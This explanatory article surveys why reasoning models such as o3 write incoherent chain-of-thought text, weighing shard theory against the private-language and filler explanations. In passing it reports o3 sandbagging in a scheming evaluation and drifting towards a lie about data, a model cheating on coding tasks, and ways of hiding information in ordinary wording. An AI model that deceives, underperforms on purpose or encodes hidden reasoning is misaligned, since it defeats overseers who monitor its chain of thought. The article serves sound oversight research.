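# Conflicting learned tendencies in AI models as a cause of incoherent reasoning text

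## What strange reasoning text looks like and why it needs explaining

Many AI language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text usually reads like a person's notes on a problem, but in some models parts of it become strange after long training. Ordinary words appear in odd senses, a phrase repeats ten times or more, a Chinese word appears in the middle of an English sentence, or the model keeps writing an answer while saying that the answer is wrong. Researchers disagree about the reasons. One proposal is that training gives a model several partly independent tendencies, and that the text becomes incoherent when two of them are active at once. Others are that the strange text is a useful private shorthand, or that it is a useless by-product of training.

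The best-known examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. That year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, tested o3 for scheming, in which a model pretends to agree with its developers' aims while working towards others. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), Apollo had limited access to the model's normally hidden reasoning throughout the project, which is probably why so much of the discussion focuses on o3.

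In one of the tests, o3 was handling scientific data. According to *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (2026), an essay for general readers, the model was moving towards a lie about the data. Its reasoning included the words "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage in which o3 had to state, true or false, whether it had been sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, describes a sandbagging test in which the model answers questions after learning that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as the removal of the ability being tested. The quoted reasoning starts clearly, then turns into "they vantage—they escalate—they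 disclaim", repeats those words more than ten times, and breaks off with "Ok I'm going insane". o3 then returns to plain English and acknowledges that it had held back. Another excerpt begins with a sensible guess about how other people will check the work and continues "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

### Tokens, rewards and the wording of the reasoning

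A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Common strings tend to be single tokens, while rare ones usually take several, so a shorter spelling can take more tokens. According to the blog post *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, "Dog" is one token in DeepSeek V3.2 and the abbreviation "Dg" is two.

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

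pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Each token is about 2.7 times as likely as one whose logit is a point lower. The software draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The input for each new token therefore includes everything the model has already written, even if it is nonsense.

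That is also why a chain of thought helps. A model can do only so much computation in the single pass that produces one token, and writing down intermediate results gets around this limit. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* compares this to scratch paper: someone multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 in their head soon loses track, but if they write down the first partial product, 17,468, they can stop holding it in mind. Users of the forum 4chan described the technique for GPT-3 in late 2020, and its name comes from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. Developers later found that they could also use the text to monitor the model. The same essay recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) on a model that sometimes cheated at coding tasks. The researchers caught about 60% of its most widespread tricks when they looked only at the code, and 95% when they also read the chain of thought.

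Developers now train models to reason at length, largely through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, and an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer or a run of tests on a program, gives a reward to each attempt whose final answer passes. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that successful attempts become more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment after one attempt points in the direction

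(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ)

where R is the reward for the attempt, b is the average reward over several attempts at the same problem, yₜ is the t-th token the model wrote, and ∇ log p(yₜ) is the change of parameters that raises the probability of that token fastest. The factor (R − b) is the same for every token in the attempt. If the answer passes, a clever step and a stray "marinade" get the same encouragement.

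That expression does not depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning. Human languages change too, but slowly, because speakers who drift too far from common usage are no longer understood. No listener has to understand a chain of thought, so a passage that baffles every human reader still receives full reward if the right answer follows it.

In practice, developers add other terms to the training objective, so the wording is rarely completely unconstrained. Many set-ups penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, a model trained on human text. A commenter on 1a3orn's post doubts that this guarantees readable reasoning, and gives the example of a program that learns to land a simulated lunar craft under the same kind of penalty. After touchdown, the program keeps firing the craft's rockets at random, because random firing resembles what it did before training. DeepSeek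 also added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language and, for V3.2, a penalty on length.

Safety fine-tuning is later training that teaches a model rules of conduct. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini mentions deliberative alignment, the company's method for teaching its reasoning models to reason about written safety policies before they respond. For the scheming study, OpenAI wrote a set of rules, the first of which forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and trained a version of o3 on them. The rate of covert actions in the tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The Decoder's article *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the training combined reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample texts. If those samples include reasoning, supervised fine-tuning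 directly trains the wording of the chain of thought, whereas a reward for correct answers does not.

### Five kinds of strange text

The mildest kind is familiar words used with new meanings. In o3's reasoning, "watchers" often means the people who might be checking on the model, as in a remark about wanting "to appear plausible to watchers". The Decoder adds "fudge" and "cunning", which are associated with breaking rules, and contrasts them with "illusions" and "overshadow", whose meaning shifts from one passage to the next. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes attributed its tests to the wrong organisation, such as the research group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are not sure that this was a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Readers can often work out such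 words from context, and some of 1a3orn's commenters saw nothing odd in "watchers". But the words are easy to miss because the sentences around them look normal, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" used as names for oversight.

A loop is a word, phrase or symbol repeated many times in a row, like "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" in the sandbagging passage. GPT-5's reasoning in METR's evaluation also contained long blocks of dots, and one reader counted exactly 16 dots in nearly every block.

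Another kind of strange text, token soup, is a nearly random run of unrelated words and word fragments. In the middle of a chemistry problem, DeepSeek's R1 model wrote "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Token soup may have little to do with how R1 learned to reason. The example comes from an experiment by Arun Jose, who posts as Jozdien, in which R1 answered hard science questions and another model graded how illegible its reasoning was. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) repeated the experiment with R1 hosted by a different company. About 20% of the reasoning texts had scored 7 or worse for illegibility on the original host, but none did on the new one, where R1 also got slightly more answers right (40.5% against 36.6%). Jose replied that he found this convincing evidence of a bad set-up on the first host. No official DeepSeek deployment of R1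 was available for comparison, but a fault in how the first company ran the model looks like the best explanation for most of the token soup.

Mixing human languages is usually less disruptive. DeepSeek V3.2 sometimes puts the Chinese for "at least" into an English sentence, where it makes sense, even though the model was rewarded for sticking to one language. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* quotes a count by Apollo from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 coding model. Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, and that the foreign words often fit the meaning of the sentence.

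Anthropic uses the term "answer thrashing" for when a model keeps writing an answer that its own reasoning rejects. *Answer Thrashing*, a web digest of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which the model had worked out that a power was either 405 or 810 milliwatts but kept writing "81.0 mW". It also wrote, "I keep writing the wrong number!" Such text is strange even when every sentence is good English, because the answer the model writes doesn't match the conclusion it reached.

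The five kinds overlap. Odd words make up much of o3's looping, and Apollo found the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex more often where its reasoning had already degraded into repetition. It is still safest to treat the kinds separately, because they may have different causes. For example, a badly configured server could explain R1's token soup without explaining "watchers" or the 81.0 milliwatts.

### Six proposed causes

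The missing constraint on wording explains how a chain of thought could depart from ordinary English, but not why o3's took the form it did. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* asks why, if o3 was using shorthand to save effort, it would write the same word several times in a row. A second commenter, who had read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other model families, had found nothing remotely as weird as o3's. A third objected that the developers of those models may have trained the reasoning to be readable without telling anyone. If so, plain English from those models is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does without that intervention.

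1a3orn's post, which appeared in October 2025, complains that speculation on the matter tends to narrow too quickly to one or two hypotheses. It sets out six, any of which could operate alongside the others:

1. New better language: the model develops its own vocabulary because reasoning in it earns more reward.
2. Spandrels: training reinforces a useless habit because the habit happened to occur alongside successful reasoning.
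3. Context refresh: filler text puts distance between the model and a stale line of thought, so that a fresh one has a better chance.
4. Deliberate obfuscation: the model writes strangely in order to hide its reasoning from human readers.
5. Natural drift: wording wanders during training because nothing holds it to human language, with no gain in usefulness required.
6. Conflicting shards: learned tendencies that each work well in their own settings become active together, and the conflict comes out as incoherent text.

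A "shard", in the last item, is a learned influence on behaviour that past reward has strengthened and that is active in some contexts. The term comes from shard theory, an account of what training builds inside a learning system. 1a3orn thinks deliberate obfuscation is an unlikely explanation, because it has no obvious way to arise unless developers train on the contents of the reasoning, and suspects that several of the other explanations combine. For example, a stumble might begin as a spandrel, persist because it happens to refresh the context, and end up as part of a working vocabulary.

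People who read chains of thought to check on a model need to know which of these explanations is right, because each calls for a different response. They would have to learn to translate a private vocabulary, could skip a spandrel (a by-product of training with no function of its own), and might take a clash between learned tendencies as a warning about the model itself. Until they know, they can interpret the same text in many ways. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes the reasoning as compatible with many mutually exclusive accounts of why the model acted as it did.

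## The view that clashing learned tendencies produce it

1a3orn took the word "shard" from *The shard theory of human values*, a 2022 post by AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner on how people come to care about the things they do. They argue that a few simple built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of tasting sugar, shape most human values over a lifetime of learning. They use "value" broadly, for any influence on a person's decisions that depends on the situation, so a weakness for doughnuts counts as well as love of family. Since few people would call a weakness for doughnuts a value, Pope and Turner prefer the term "doughnut shard".

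*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, briefly summarizes the idea. Someone sees a friend smile, which is rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Afterwards the person is more inclined to spend time with that friend, especially when the friend is nearby.

### How rewards build shards

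Pope and Turner's main example is a baby drinking apple juice. Sugar on the tongue sets off a reward circuit that is present from birth. The reward strengthens whatever the brain was computing just before, so the baby becomes more likely to do the same thing in a similar situation. Early on, the baby learns little more than a reflex to move an arm towards a juice pouch in the middle of its visual field.

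This reflex doesn't help when the pouch is out of sight. But suppose the baby has begun to keep track of what is in the room, and there is juice behind her. She happens to turn around, sees the pouch, and grabs it by reflex. The reward strengthens both the turn and the grab, and makes her more likely to turn when she senses that juice is behind her. After many episodes like this, she has a collection of responses that lead to juice in different circumstances. Pope and Turner call the collection a juice shard and its parts subshards.

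A shard has the most influence in situations like those in which reward formed it. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few would donate the cost of the shoes to save a child far away. People have mostly been rewarded for helping children in person.

The brain cannot tell exactly which computation earned a reward. Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the research programme, suggests that the brain could plausibly follow a crude rule of strengthening everything that was active in the last 30 seconds, except what was already active before that. If a baby's crying happens to bring a lollipop within reach, the rule strengthens the crying and random movements along with the reaching. Udell expects most of these random "jitters" to fade because they don't reliably lead to more rewards, but thinks that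 some survive as rote tics in particular situations.

RLVR assigns credit in a similarly crude way, because all the tokens in a chain of thought share one reward. In shard theory's terms, the text so far is the context and the next token is the action. Rewarding a correct answer strengthens all the computations that helped produce the tokens before it, whether or not they contributed to the answer.

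Unlike a newborn, a language model starts reinforcement learning with a huge stock of habits from the text it was trained on. In a reply to a commenter, 1a3orn cites several papers which find that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has. If that is right, a reasoning model's shards are probably old writing habits that reward has strengthened and tied to new situations. Udell is less confident in the theory's predictions for models trained only on a fixed body of text than in those for reinforcement-learning agents.

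### When two shards are active at once

A child who has learned to go after juice and to approach friendly adults will sometimes find both in the same room. Pope and Turner describe the competition between these learned tendencies, which they call shards, as bidding. Each active shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely, and the brain has to arrive at one plan. In their view, most shards pursue goals only in the limited sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does, so bidding doesn't imply that a mind is made up of small people.

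*An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* proposes that training a neural network builds loosely connected subnetworks, each of which produces a behaviour that earned reward in the past. A subnetwork becomes more active the more the current situation resembles those in which its behaviour was rewarded. Several can be active at once, and they compete to control the output through something like a softmax.

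Because of this competition, a baby may keep turning back and forth between the juice and the adult and get neither. Pope and Turner expect a series of small penalties to teach the baby to choose one plan and stick to it. Some conflicts last into adulthood, though. Udell gives the example of someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. Other shards keep this person away from anything to do with alcohol for a while, but when a drink appears, the alcohol shard controls what the person does.

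1a3orn's conflicting-shards hypothesis extends the idea to chains of thought. Under this hypothesis, an unusual situation activates two algorithms that don't fit together, and the model writes something no person would write.

The case for this view rests mainly on analogies with people. In one of 1a3orn's examples, a distracted person making breakfast puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge, although they know where both belong. Another is the Stroop effect, in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in blue. They make more mistakes than when the word and colour match, because they read the word automatically.

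Language models have trouble with the Stroop test too. *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, from Neuroscience News, reports an experiment on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all released in 2025. As the lists of words grew longer, the models' accuracy fell to near zero while people's stayed stable. The article attributes this to the models' failure to suppress reading. This is some evidence that a strong habit can override an instruction in a language model, but the models gave wrong answers rather than writing nonsense.

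1a3orn suggests that people seldom produce such incoherent language because babbling is embarrassing and they can keep their confused thoughts to themselves. A model can act only by producing tokens, so a conflict between two of its algorithms can appear only there. This is a reasonable point about conflicts that the model fails to resolve, but it doesn't establish how many there are, since the model does a good deal of computation before each token and could resolve a conflict before it affects the text.

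The sandbagging test described earlier looks like a promising case for this view because it gave o3, a model trained to find right answers and to reason about rules of conduct, a motive to answer badly. Shortly before the "vantage" loop, o3 wrote that it had intentionally underperformed, that "we have to weigh", and that others could not see its internal reasoning. At that point, a habit of answering honestly would conflict with a habit of avoiding an unwelcome consequence.

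However, 1a3orn uses the same passage to illustrate context refresh, because o3 reasons clearly again after the loop. 1a3orn doesn't name a pair of shards that might have been active in o3, so the passage shows only that the hypothesis fits at least one example.

### A three-token example

The consequences of a clash depend on how the model combines the two tendencies. Suppose a model has to choose between three tokens, A, B and C, with logits invented here for illustration. Tendency 1 gives them logits of 4, 0 and 2.5, and tendency 2 gives them 0, 4 and 2.5. A ranks first under tendency 1, B ranks first under tendency 2, and C ranks second under both.

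If the model adds the two sets of logits, the totals are 4, 4 and 5. The probability of C is then

e⁵ / (e⁴ + e⁴ + e⁵) ≈ 0.58

Alternatively, the model might follow one tendency at a time and choose between them at random before each token. The results are quite different:

| Active tendencies | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency 1 alone | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Tendency 2 alone | 1% | 81% | 18% |
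| Both, with logits added | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Both, switching at random | 41% | 41% | 18% |

C does so well under addition because adding logits is equivalent to multiplying the two probabilities for each token and rescaling. Before rescaling, A scores about 0.81 × 0.015, or 0.012, while C scores 0.18 × 0.18, or 0.032. C scores higher because both tendencies give it a moderate probability, whereas each gives the other's most likely token a very low one. C would therefore appear in the text most of the time, even though neither tendency alone makes it the most likely token.

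With random switching, the text alternates between A and B, and C is no more common than before. If the model switched less often, say once every few sentences, the text would read as two fluent lines of thought interrupting each other. The 81.0 milliwatt case looks more like this, because the protests and the wrong answer were each readable. Words such as "marinade" in the middle of a sentence look more like the result of addition, since they belong to neither line of thought.

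Shard theory does not specify which rule applies, and the competition described in *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* could follow either. A commenter on that post thinks shards sometimes influence the output directly, particularly when they are more like reflexes, and sometimes compete for control of a planning process that then chooses the output. Direct influences might add up, while a planning process might follow one shard and ignore the rest.

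The design of current language models gives some support to the assumption that tendencies combine by addition. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer adds its result to a running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* suggests that this additive structure could encourage separate, shard-like circuits. But transformers also rescale the total before they compute the logits, and one circuit can suppress another in an earlier layer, so a plain sum is at best an approximation. If the model averaged the two sets of logits instead of adding them, for example, C would still be the most likely option, but with a probability of 45%.

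### How an odd word can turn into a loop

A clash at one token can affect many later ones, because everything the model writes becomes part of its input. 1a3orn notes that the immediately preceding text strongly influences what a model does next, and a commenter on the post points to language models' well-known bias towards repetition. Once a word has appeared a few times, the repetition alone makes it likely to appear again.

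The three-token example shows the effect if each recent C raises the logit of C by 0.5, another invented figure. With both tendencies active and their logits added, the probability of C starts at 58% and rises to 69% after one C, 79% after two, and 91% after four.

If tendency 2 switches off after the fourth C, the conflict ends, but the loop is still more likely than not to continue. Tendency 1 alone would normally give C a probability of 18%, but four copies in the recent text raise that to 62%. A long loop may therefore be very weak evidence of how long the two tendencies were in conflict.

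It is also weak evidence that there was a conflict at all. A bias towards repetition would just as readily extend a loop that began by accident, and the commenter who mentions the bias uses it to support the spandrel explanation. Feedback of this kind also doesn't explain how loops end. In the example, the probability of C only goes up, but o3 eventually wrote "Let's step back" and answered the question.

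### What the hypothesis predicts

1a3orn expects this cause to produce strange text mainly on atypical questions. Training on familiar questions provides many chances to resolve conflicts between shards, much as people can learn with practice to ignore the distracting words in a Stroop test. Incoherence should therefore appear, for example, when a prompt combines two difficult questions on topics that usually come separately.

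Models have less practice with unusual questions of any kind, so a model might write badly about an unfamiliar topic because none of its learned tendencies suit it, even if no two of them conflict. A clash is a more plausible explanation when a model reasons clearly about each of two questions alone but incoherently when given both together, although the combined question may also be harder.

Some of o3's vocabulary fits this prediction poorly. According to 1a3orn, "marinade" is far more common in o3's reasoning than in ordinary writing, even when it is working on dull science puzzles. A defender of the hypothesis could say that something in those puzzles also makes two tendencies conflict, but would then have to explain what it is.

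By the same reasoning about practice, the hypothesis also predicts that clashing tendencies alone should not greatly increase strange text during training. This agrees with Pope and Turner's account of the baby, who learns to stop dithering between the juice and the adult.

RLVR may be less effective than a baby's experience at removing such conflicts. The baby gets no juice until she stops dithering, but a model that writes "vantage" ten times and then gives the right answer receives the full reward, unless the developers have added a penalty on length or wording. So RLVR mainly removes the conflicts that lead to wrong answers, and harmless ones could last a long time.

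That explains why the strange text might persist, but not why it would grow. A later stage of training, such as safety fine-tuning, might add a tendency that clashes with an old one. Strange text should then jump at that stage and level off or decline afterward. A gradual rise throughout RLVR would be harder to explain. A conflict could still have started it, but the growth would come from reward reinforcing the odd words that the conflict produced.

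### Objections

Shards have no agreed mathematical definition. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* quotes Pope and Turner's definition of a shard as "the contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". Even someone with full access to a network's parameters could not use this to decide where one shard stops and the next begins, because it leaves open what counts as a single computation and how similar two reinforcement events have to be. Until these points are settled, "two shards clashed" could simply redescribe any odd behaviour after the fact.

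A network may also have no separate parts. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* considers a "one-big-circuit" alternative, in which every reward slightly changes the whole network and the probability of every action. The post describes the evidence from studies of networks' internals as mixed, with image models looking more like one big circuit and transformers more like a set of separable circuits.

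The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger doubts that shards add much even as a description. In a comment on Pope and Turner's post, he compares their account to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program with a component called the value head that learns from rewards. In his view, shard theory replaces the value head with a collection of shards but makes no predictions beyond those that follow from calling it a neural network. If he is right, saying that o3 has shards adds little to saying that it learned from rewards. The conflicting-shards hypothesis also requires tendencies separate enough for one to be active without the other.

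*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes a way to define "shard" precisely. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters slightly. The post suggests collecting many of these changes and training a sparse autoencoder on them. This small network learns a dictionary of basic patterns and tries to rebuild each change from only a few of them. Each pattern would be a direction of change that recurs across many rewards, and the post would call it a shard.

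With that definition, researchers could check whether two particular shards were both active when a passage turned strange. But the post is a proposal that reports no experiment, and it describes its own choices as somewhat arbitrary. Parameter changes are so large that storing enough of them would be difficult, the autoencoder could be too big to train, and no small set of patterns might be able to rebuild the changes. The post cites a 2025 paper by Mukherjee and colleagues as some encouragement on this last point, because they found that reinforcement learning makes sparse changes to language models.

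*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* treats shards more abstractly, as players whose bidding power depends on the context. One commenter asked how anyone could test the theory in reality.

The conflicting-shards hypothesis requires only two dispositions that researchers can switch on and off separately. They could look for these in a network without a finished definition of a shard. The hypothesis also doesn't depend on whether Pope and Turner are right about human values.

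Another reader of Pope and Turner's post asked them for falsifiable predictions. They replied that the easiest way to refute the theory is through its assumptions. They said it would fail if the brain did not use reinforcement learning, and would probably leave out most of the explanation if evolution had built specialised machinery for each part of human psychology. They conceded that the theory doesn't rule out many particular values or actions, since a suitable history of rewards could produce a wide range of them.

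This answer helps little with language models. Everyone agrees that o3 went through reinforcement learning, so checking for it tests nothing. But Pope and Turner also argue that their theory limits what one should expect to see. Their example is a made-up claim that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. Ordinary life contains no rewards that would connect sunflowers with timidity, so according to the theory the claim should be false.

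By the same standard, anyone who blames a strange passage of reasoning text on a clash should be able to name the two tendencies and point to the rewards that plausibly built each. 1a3orn does not attempt this for "vantage" or "marinade". OpenAI's staff may be able to, but outsiders don't have o3's training records. Until someone does, the hypothesis can fit almost any passage in which a model seems conflicted.

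Another criticism is that shard theorists tend to put great weight on the history of rewards and little on the design of the brain or network. Some claim that two large networks with different designs would acquire similar values if they had the same experiences in the same order. This seems doubtful for animals. A dog and a child share many brain structures and can grow up in the same house, yet value very different things. Twin studies also suggest that genes account for about half of the differences in personality traits between people.

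Pope and Turner's side can partly reply that genes affect values without specifying them. Genes might change how readily a brain region learns, or how its neurons are connected at the start, and experience would then shape the values. That could explain how a trait runs in families, but it requires them to concede that the starting design matters a good deal. Critics add that shard theory explains too little about deliberate attention, which allows someone on a diet to notice the juice and walk past it.

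A model's design matters even more for strange text than for Pope and Turner's original question. In the three-token example, the two tendencies stayed the same, and only how the model combined them determined whether C took over or A and B alternated. A complete record of o3's rewards would not settle which of these happens, because that depends on how the network is built and how training changed the connections between its parts.

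A clash between two habits also does not readily explain why a model would write "marinade". When people's habits conflict, they usually make recognisable mistakes, such as saying "red" instead of "blue" or putting the milk in the cupboard. Udell's drinker behaves in a familiar way at every stage, and only the alternation between stages is strange. Pope and Turner's shards mostly compete over plans. If a model settled on a plan before it chose its words, as in one of the possible designs in *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, a conflict would appear as indecision in ordinary English, such as "we should admit it, but we could hide it, but we should admit it". The conflict would have to affect the choice of individual tokens to produce odd words.

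Even then, simply adding logits does not favour nonsense. C won in the example because each tendency gave it a fairly high logit. "Disclaim" could win this way, since it would fit both a passage that admits something and one that denies it. But it is hard to think of two sensible lines of thought in which "marinade" would be the second most likely word.

Suppose instead that C is replaced by 1,000 unrelated tokens, and that both tendencies give each of them a logit of −4. With one tendency active, the unrelated tokens have a combined probability of 25%. If the model adds the logits of the two tendencies, this falls to 0.3%, because the logit of each unrelated token drops to −8. If it averages them, the probability rises to 55%, because the logits of A and B end up closer to those of the unrelated tokens, which stay at −4. So a clash could make nonsense either much rarer or much more common,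 depending on whether the model adds or averages the logits, which the hypothesis does not specify.

o3's strange passages repeat a small set of words, including "illusions", "vantage", "disclaim" and "overshadow". Averaging conflicting tendencies could produce a jumble of tokens, but a choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens would give a different selection each time. A conflict might explain why o3's reasoning becomes incoherent at a particular moment, but something else has to explain why these words recur.

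Udell's rote tics would be one candidate. Training could have accidentally strengthened an odd word that appeared in some successful chains of thought and tied it to similar situations, without any second tendency. "Marinade" would then be a small shard itself, and shard theory could be correct about how the word got there even if no tendencies clashed.

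## The view that the strange text is useful to the model

Strange text could survive training because it helps the model. Chains of thought that contain it would then succeed more often, and reward would make it more common. A rote tic, by contrast, can survive simply because nothing removes it. In three of the six explanations on 1a3orn's list, the strange text is useful to the model: a new and better language, context refresh, and deliberate obfuscation by a model with something to hide.

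### A more efficient language

According to 1a3orn, a new language could begin with a word like "watchers", which o3 uses in a slightly special sense. Further training would give more words special senses and connections that outsiders haven't learned, until people could no longer read the text. Alternatively, the meanings of all words could shift gradually, or a model that alternates between English and Chinese could switch more and more often until the two merged. In each case, the new language would help the model solve more problems or solve them in fewer tokens.

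In the simplest form of RLVR, a correct answer gets the same reward after 800 tokens as after 1,000, so the model gets no extra reward for being brief. Suppose instead that a correct answer gets a reward of 1, minus a length penalty of 0.0001 per token. The shorter attempt then scores 0.92 and the longer one 0.90. The average is 0.91, so training makes the wording of the shorter attempt more likely and that of the longer one less likely. Over many thousands of attempts, anything that shortens the text without making the answer wrong should become more common.

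1a3orn expects a working language to follow the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, as human languages do. If r is a word's rank in order of frequency, the law makes its frequency roughly proportional to

1 / (r + b)ᵃ

where a and b are constants. With a = 1 and b = 0, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. Useless habits and filler have no particular reason to fit this pattern. But the test is weak, because random typing on a keyboard with a space bar also produces "words" whose frequencies come close to it.

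A language model can learn a private language if its developers teach it one. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added new, meaningless tokens to a model's vocabulary. During part of the training, the model read a worked solution, produced a series of these tokens, and then had to answer from the question and the new tokens alone, so the tokens had to encode whatever information from the solution the answer required. Later stages removed the worked solutions and used reinforcement learning to refine how the model used the tokens. The finished model needed up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than one reasoning in English, with comparable results on mathematics, instruction following and questions that combine several facts. The frequencies of the new tokens also followed a power law like those of natural languages.

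This is the best evidence that efficient reasoning need not be readable. It is weaker evidence on whether such a language would arise by itself, because Ramji and colleagues hid the English text on purpose and their software allowed only the new tokens in the reasoning. A model in ordinary RLVR starts with fluent English and would have to reach something better through small changes, each of which has to keep the answers correct.

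A commenter on 1a3orn's post argues that training should still favour text that passes on as much of the model's computation as possible, because the model does far more computation at each step than one token can express. Even ordinary wording can carry extra information. A plan can be described as firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart, and a choice among eight words carries three bits. Ten such choices carry 30 bits, enough to store any nine-digit number in a paragraph that looks like plain English.

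1a3orn replies that the eight words already differ in meaning, so a model that has learned those differences would do better to use them than to build an unrelated code on top. He also cites work showing that language models have difficulty learning to reason in hidden codes even when researchers try to teach them. The commenter's argument also doesn't explain strange words like "marinade", because a code made of ordinary synonyms would look normal.

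There is some evidence that the reasoning of better models is harder for others to use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models incomplete chains of thought from 12 reasoning models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the task. Across 84,000 chains of thought, those from the highest-performing and the most efficient models helped least. This could be because capable models are moving towards a private language, or because they skip steps that weaker models need, as an expert's notes do for a beginner.

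*The Unintelligibility Is Ours* looks directly for signs of compression in DeepSeek V3.2, which had a length penalty during training. The questions were puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its reasoning goes on, the model drops verbs, leaves out the spaces after commas and shortens the animals' names. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out in full.

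So the abbreviations made the text slightly longer in tokens, the only unit the penalty counted. Dropping a verb does save a token, but people do that in their notes too. The model also wrote a Chinese phrase meaning "also don't know" with the wrong last character, one that is pronounced the same as the right one. People make this error when they type Chinese by sound. The model doesn't type, so it probably picked up the error from hurried human writing. This is good evidence that V3.2's shorthand imitates human shorthand, but much weaker evidence about o3, whose loops don't resemble human notes.

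Attempts to produce a compressed language through length pressure alone have also failed so far, at least in small models. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project report from January 2026, describes a model with 7 billion parameters that earned more reward the closer its response came to a target length. With a target of 10 tokens, it still wrote about 270 and got 86.5% of the problems right, compared with 88.8% with a target of 500. In a longer run with a target of 50 tokens, it learned to hit the target almost exactly but mostly stopped doing useful reasoning. When the researchers lowered the target gradually, the responses shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The remaining reasoning was generally readable. Larger models or better rewards might give a different result, according to the report.

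Mixing existing languages is a more promising case for this view. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a preview version of QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba that often switches between English and Chinese. When the researchers gave it mathematics problems in Chinese and restricted it to that language, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. The same restriction raised accuracy on a set of Chinese school examination questions. The researchers also trained a small classifier to choose when the model should switch, which consistently improved results. Switching can therefore help, but QwQ had not learned to switch at the best moments, although one would expect it to have done so if reward had closely tuned the habit.

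DeepSeek also found that rewarding R1 for sticking to one language slightly lowered its performance, according to a company statement that Jose quotes in a comment on 1a3orn's post. This suggests that mixing languages helped the model somewhat. However, *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* points out that such a reward would also discourage the shorthand of a bilingual person solving the same problem, so the drop doesn't show that the model had invented anything.

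### Filler that breaks up a stale line of thought

Someone stuck on a problem may go for a walk and come back with a fresh idea, but a model has to keep producing tokens with its old approach still in the recent text. 1a3orn doubts that any single token could make the model ignore that text. A few hundred tokens of nonsense might work by pushing the old approach further back. If attempts with such nonsense in the middle succeeded more often, training would reward producing it.

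The strange text could be useful as filler because of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. At each step, every earlier token gets a weight, and the weights add up to one. If 1,000 tokens of filler received the same scores as 1,000 tokens of stale reasoning, the filler would about halve the reasoning's weight. But it would reduce the question's weight in the same proportion, so the stale reasoning would be just as prominent relative to the question as before. The filler would therefore be of little use unless it had another effect. If the model tended to favour recent text, for example, the filler could help by making the stale reasoning less recent.

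From this hypothesis, 1a3orn predicts that the strange text should come in large chunks, as in o3's "vantage" loop, because a single "marinade" in the middle of a sentence would not create much distance. 1a3orn also predicts that models that can use tools should write less of it, since a search result or program output also interrupts a line of thought. A fair test would compare the same model with and without tools.

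Removing the filler should also lower accuracy somewhat, or at least lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is the more sensitive measure when filler makes a rare success less rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts without filler and 10% with it. The difference for one attempt is only 5 points, but over ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success is

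1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% without filler

1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 65% with filler

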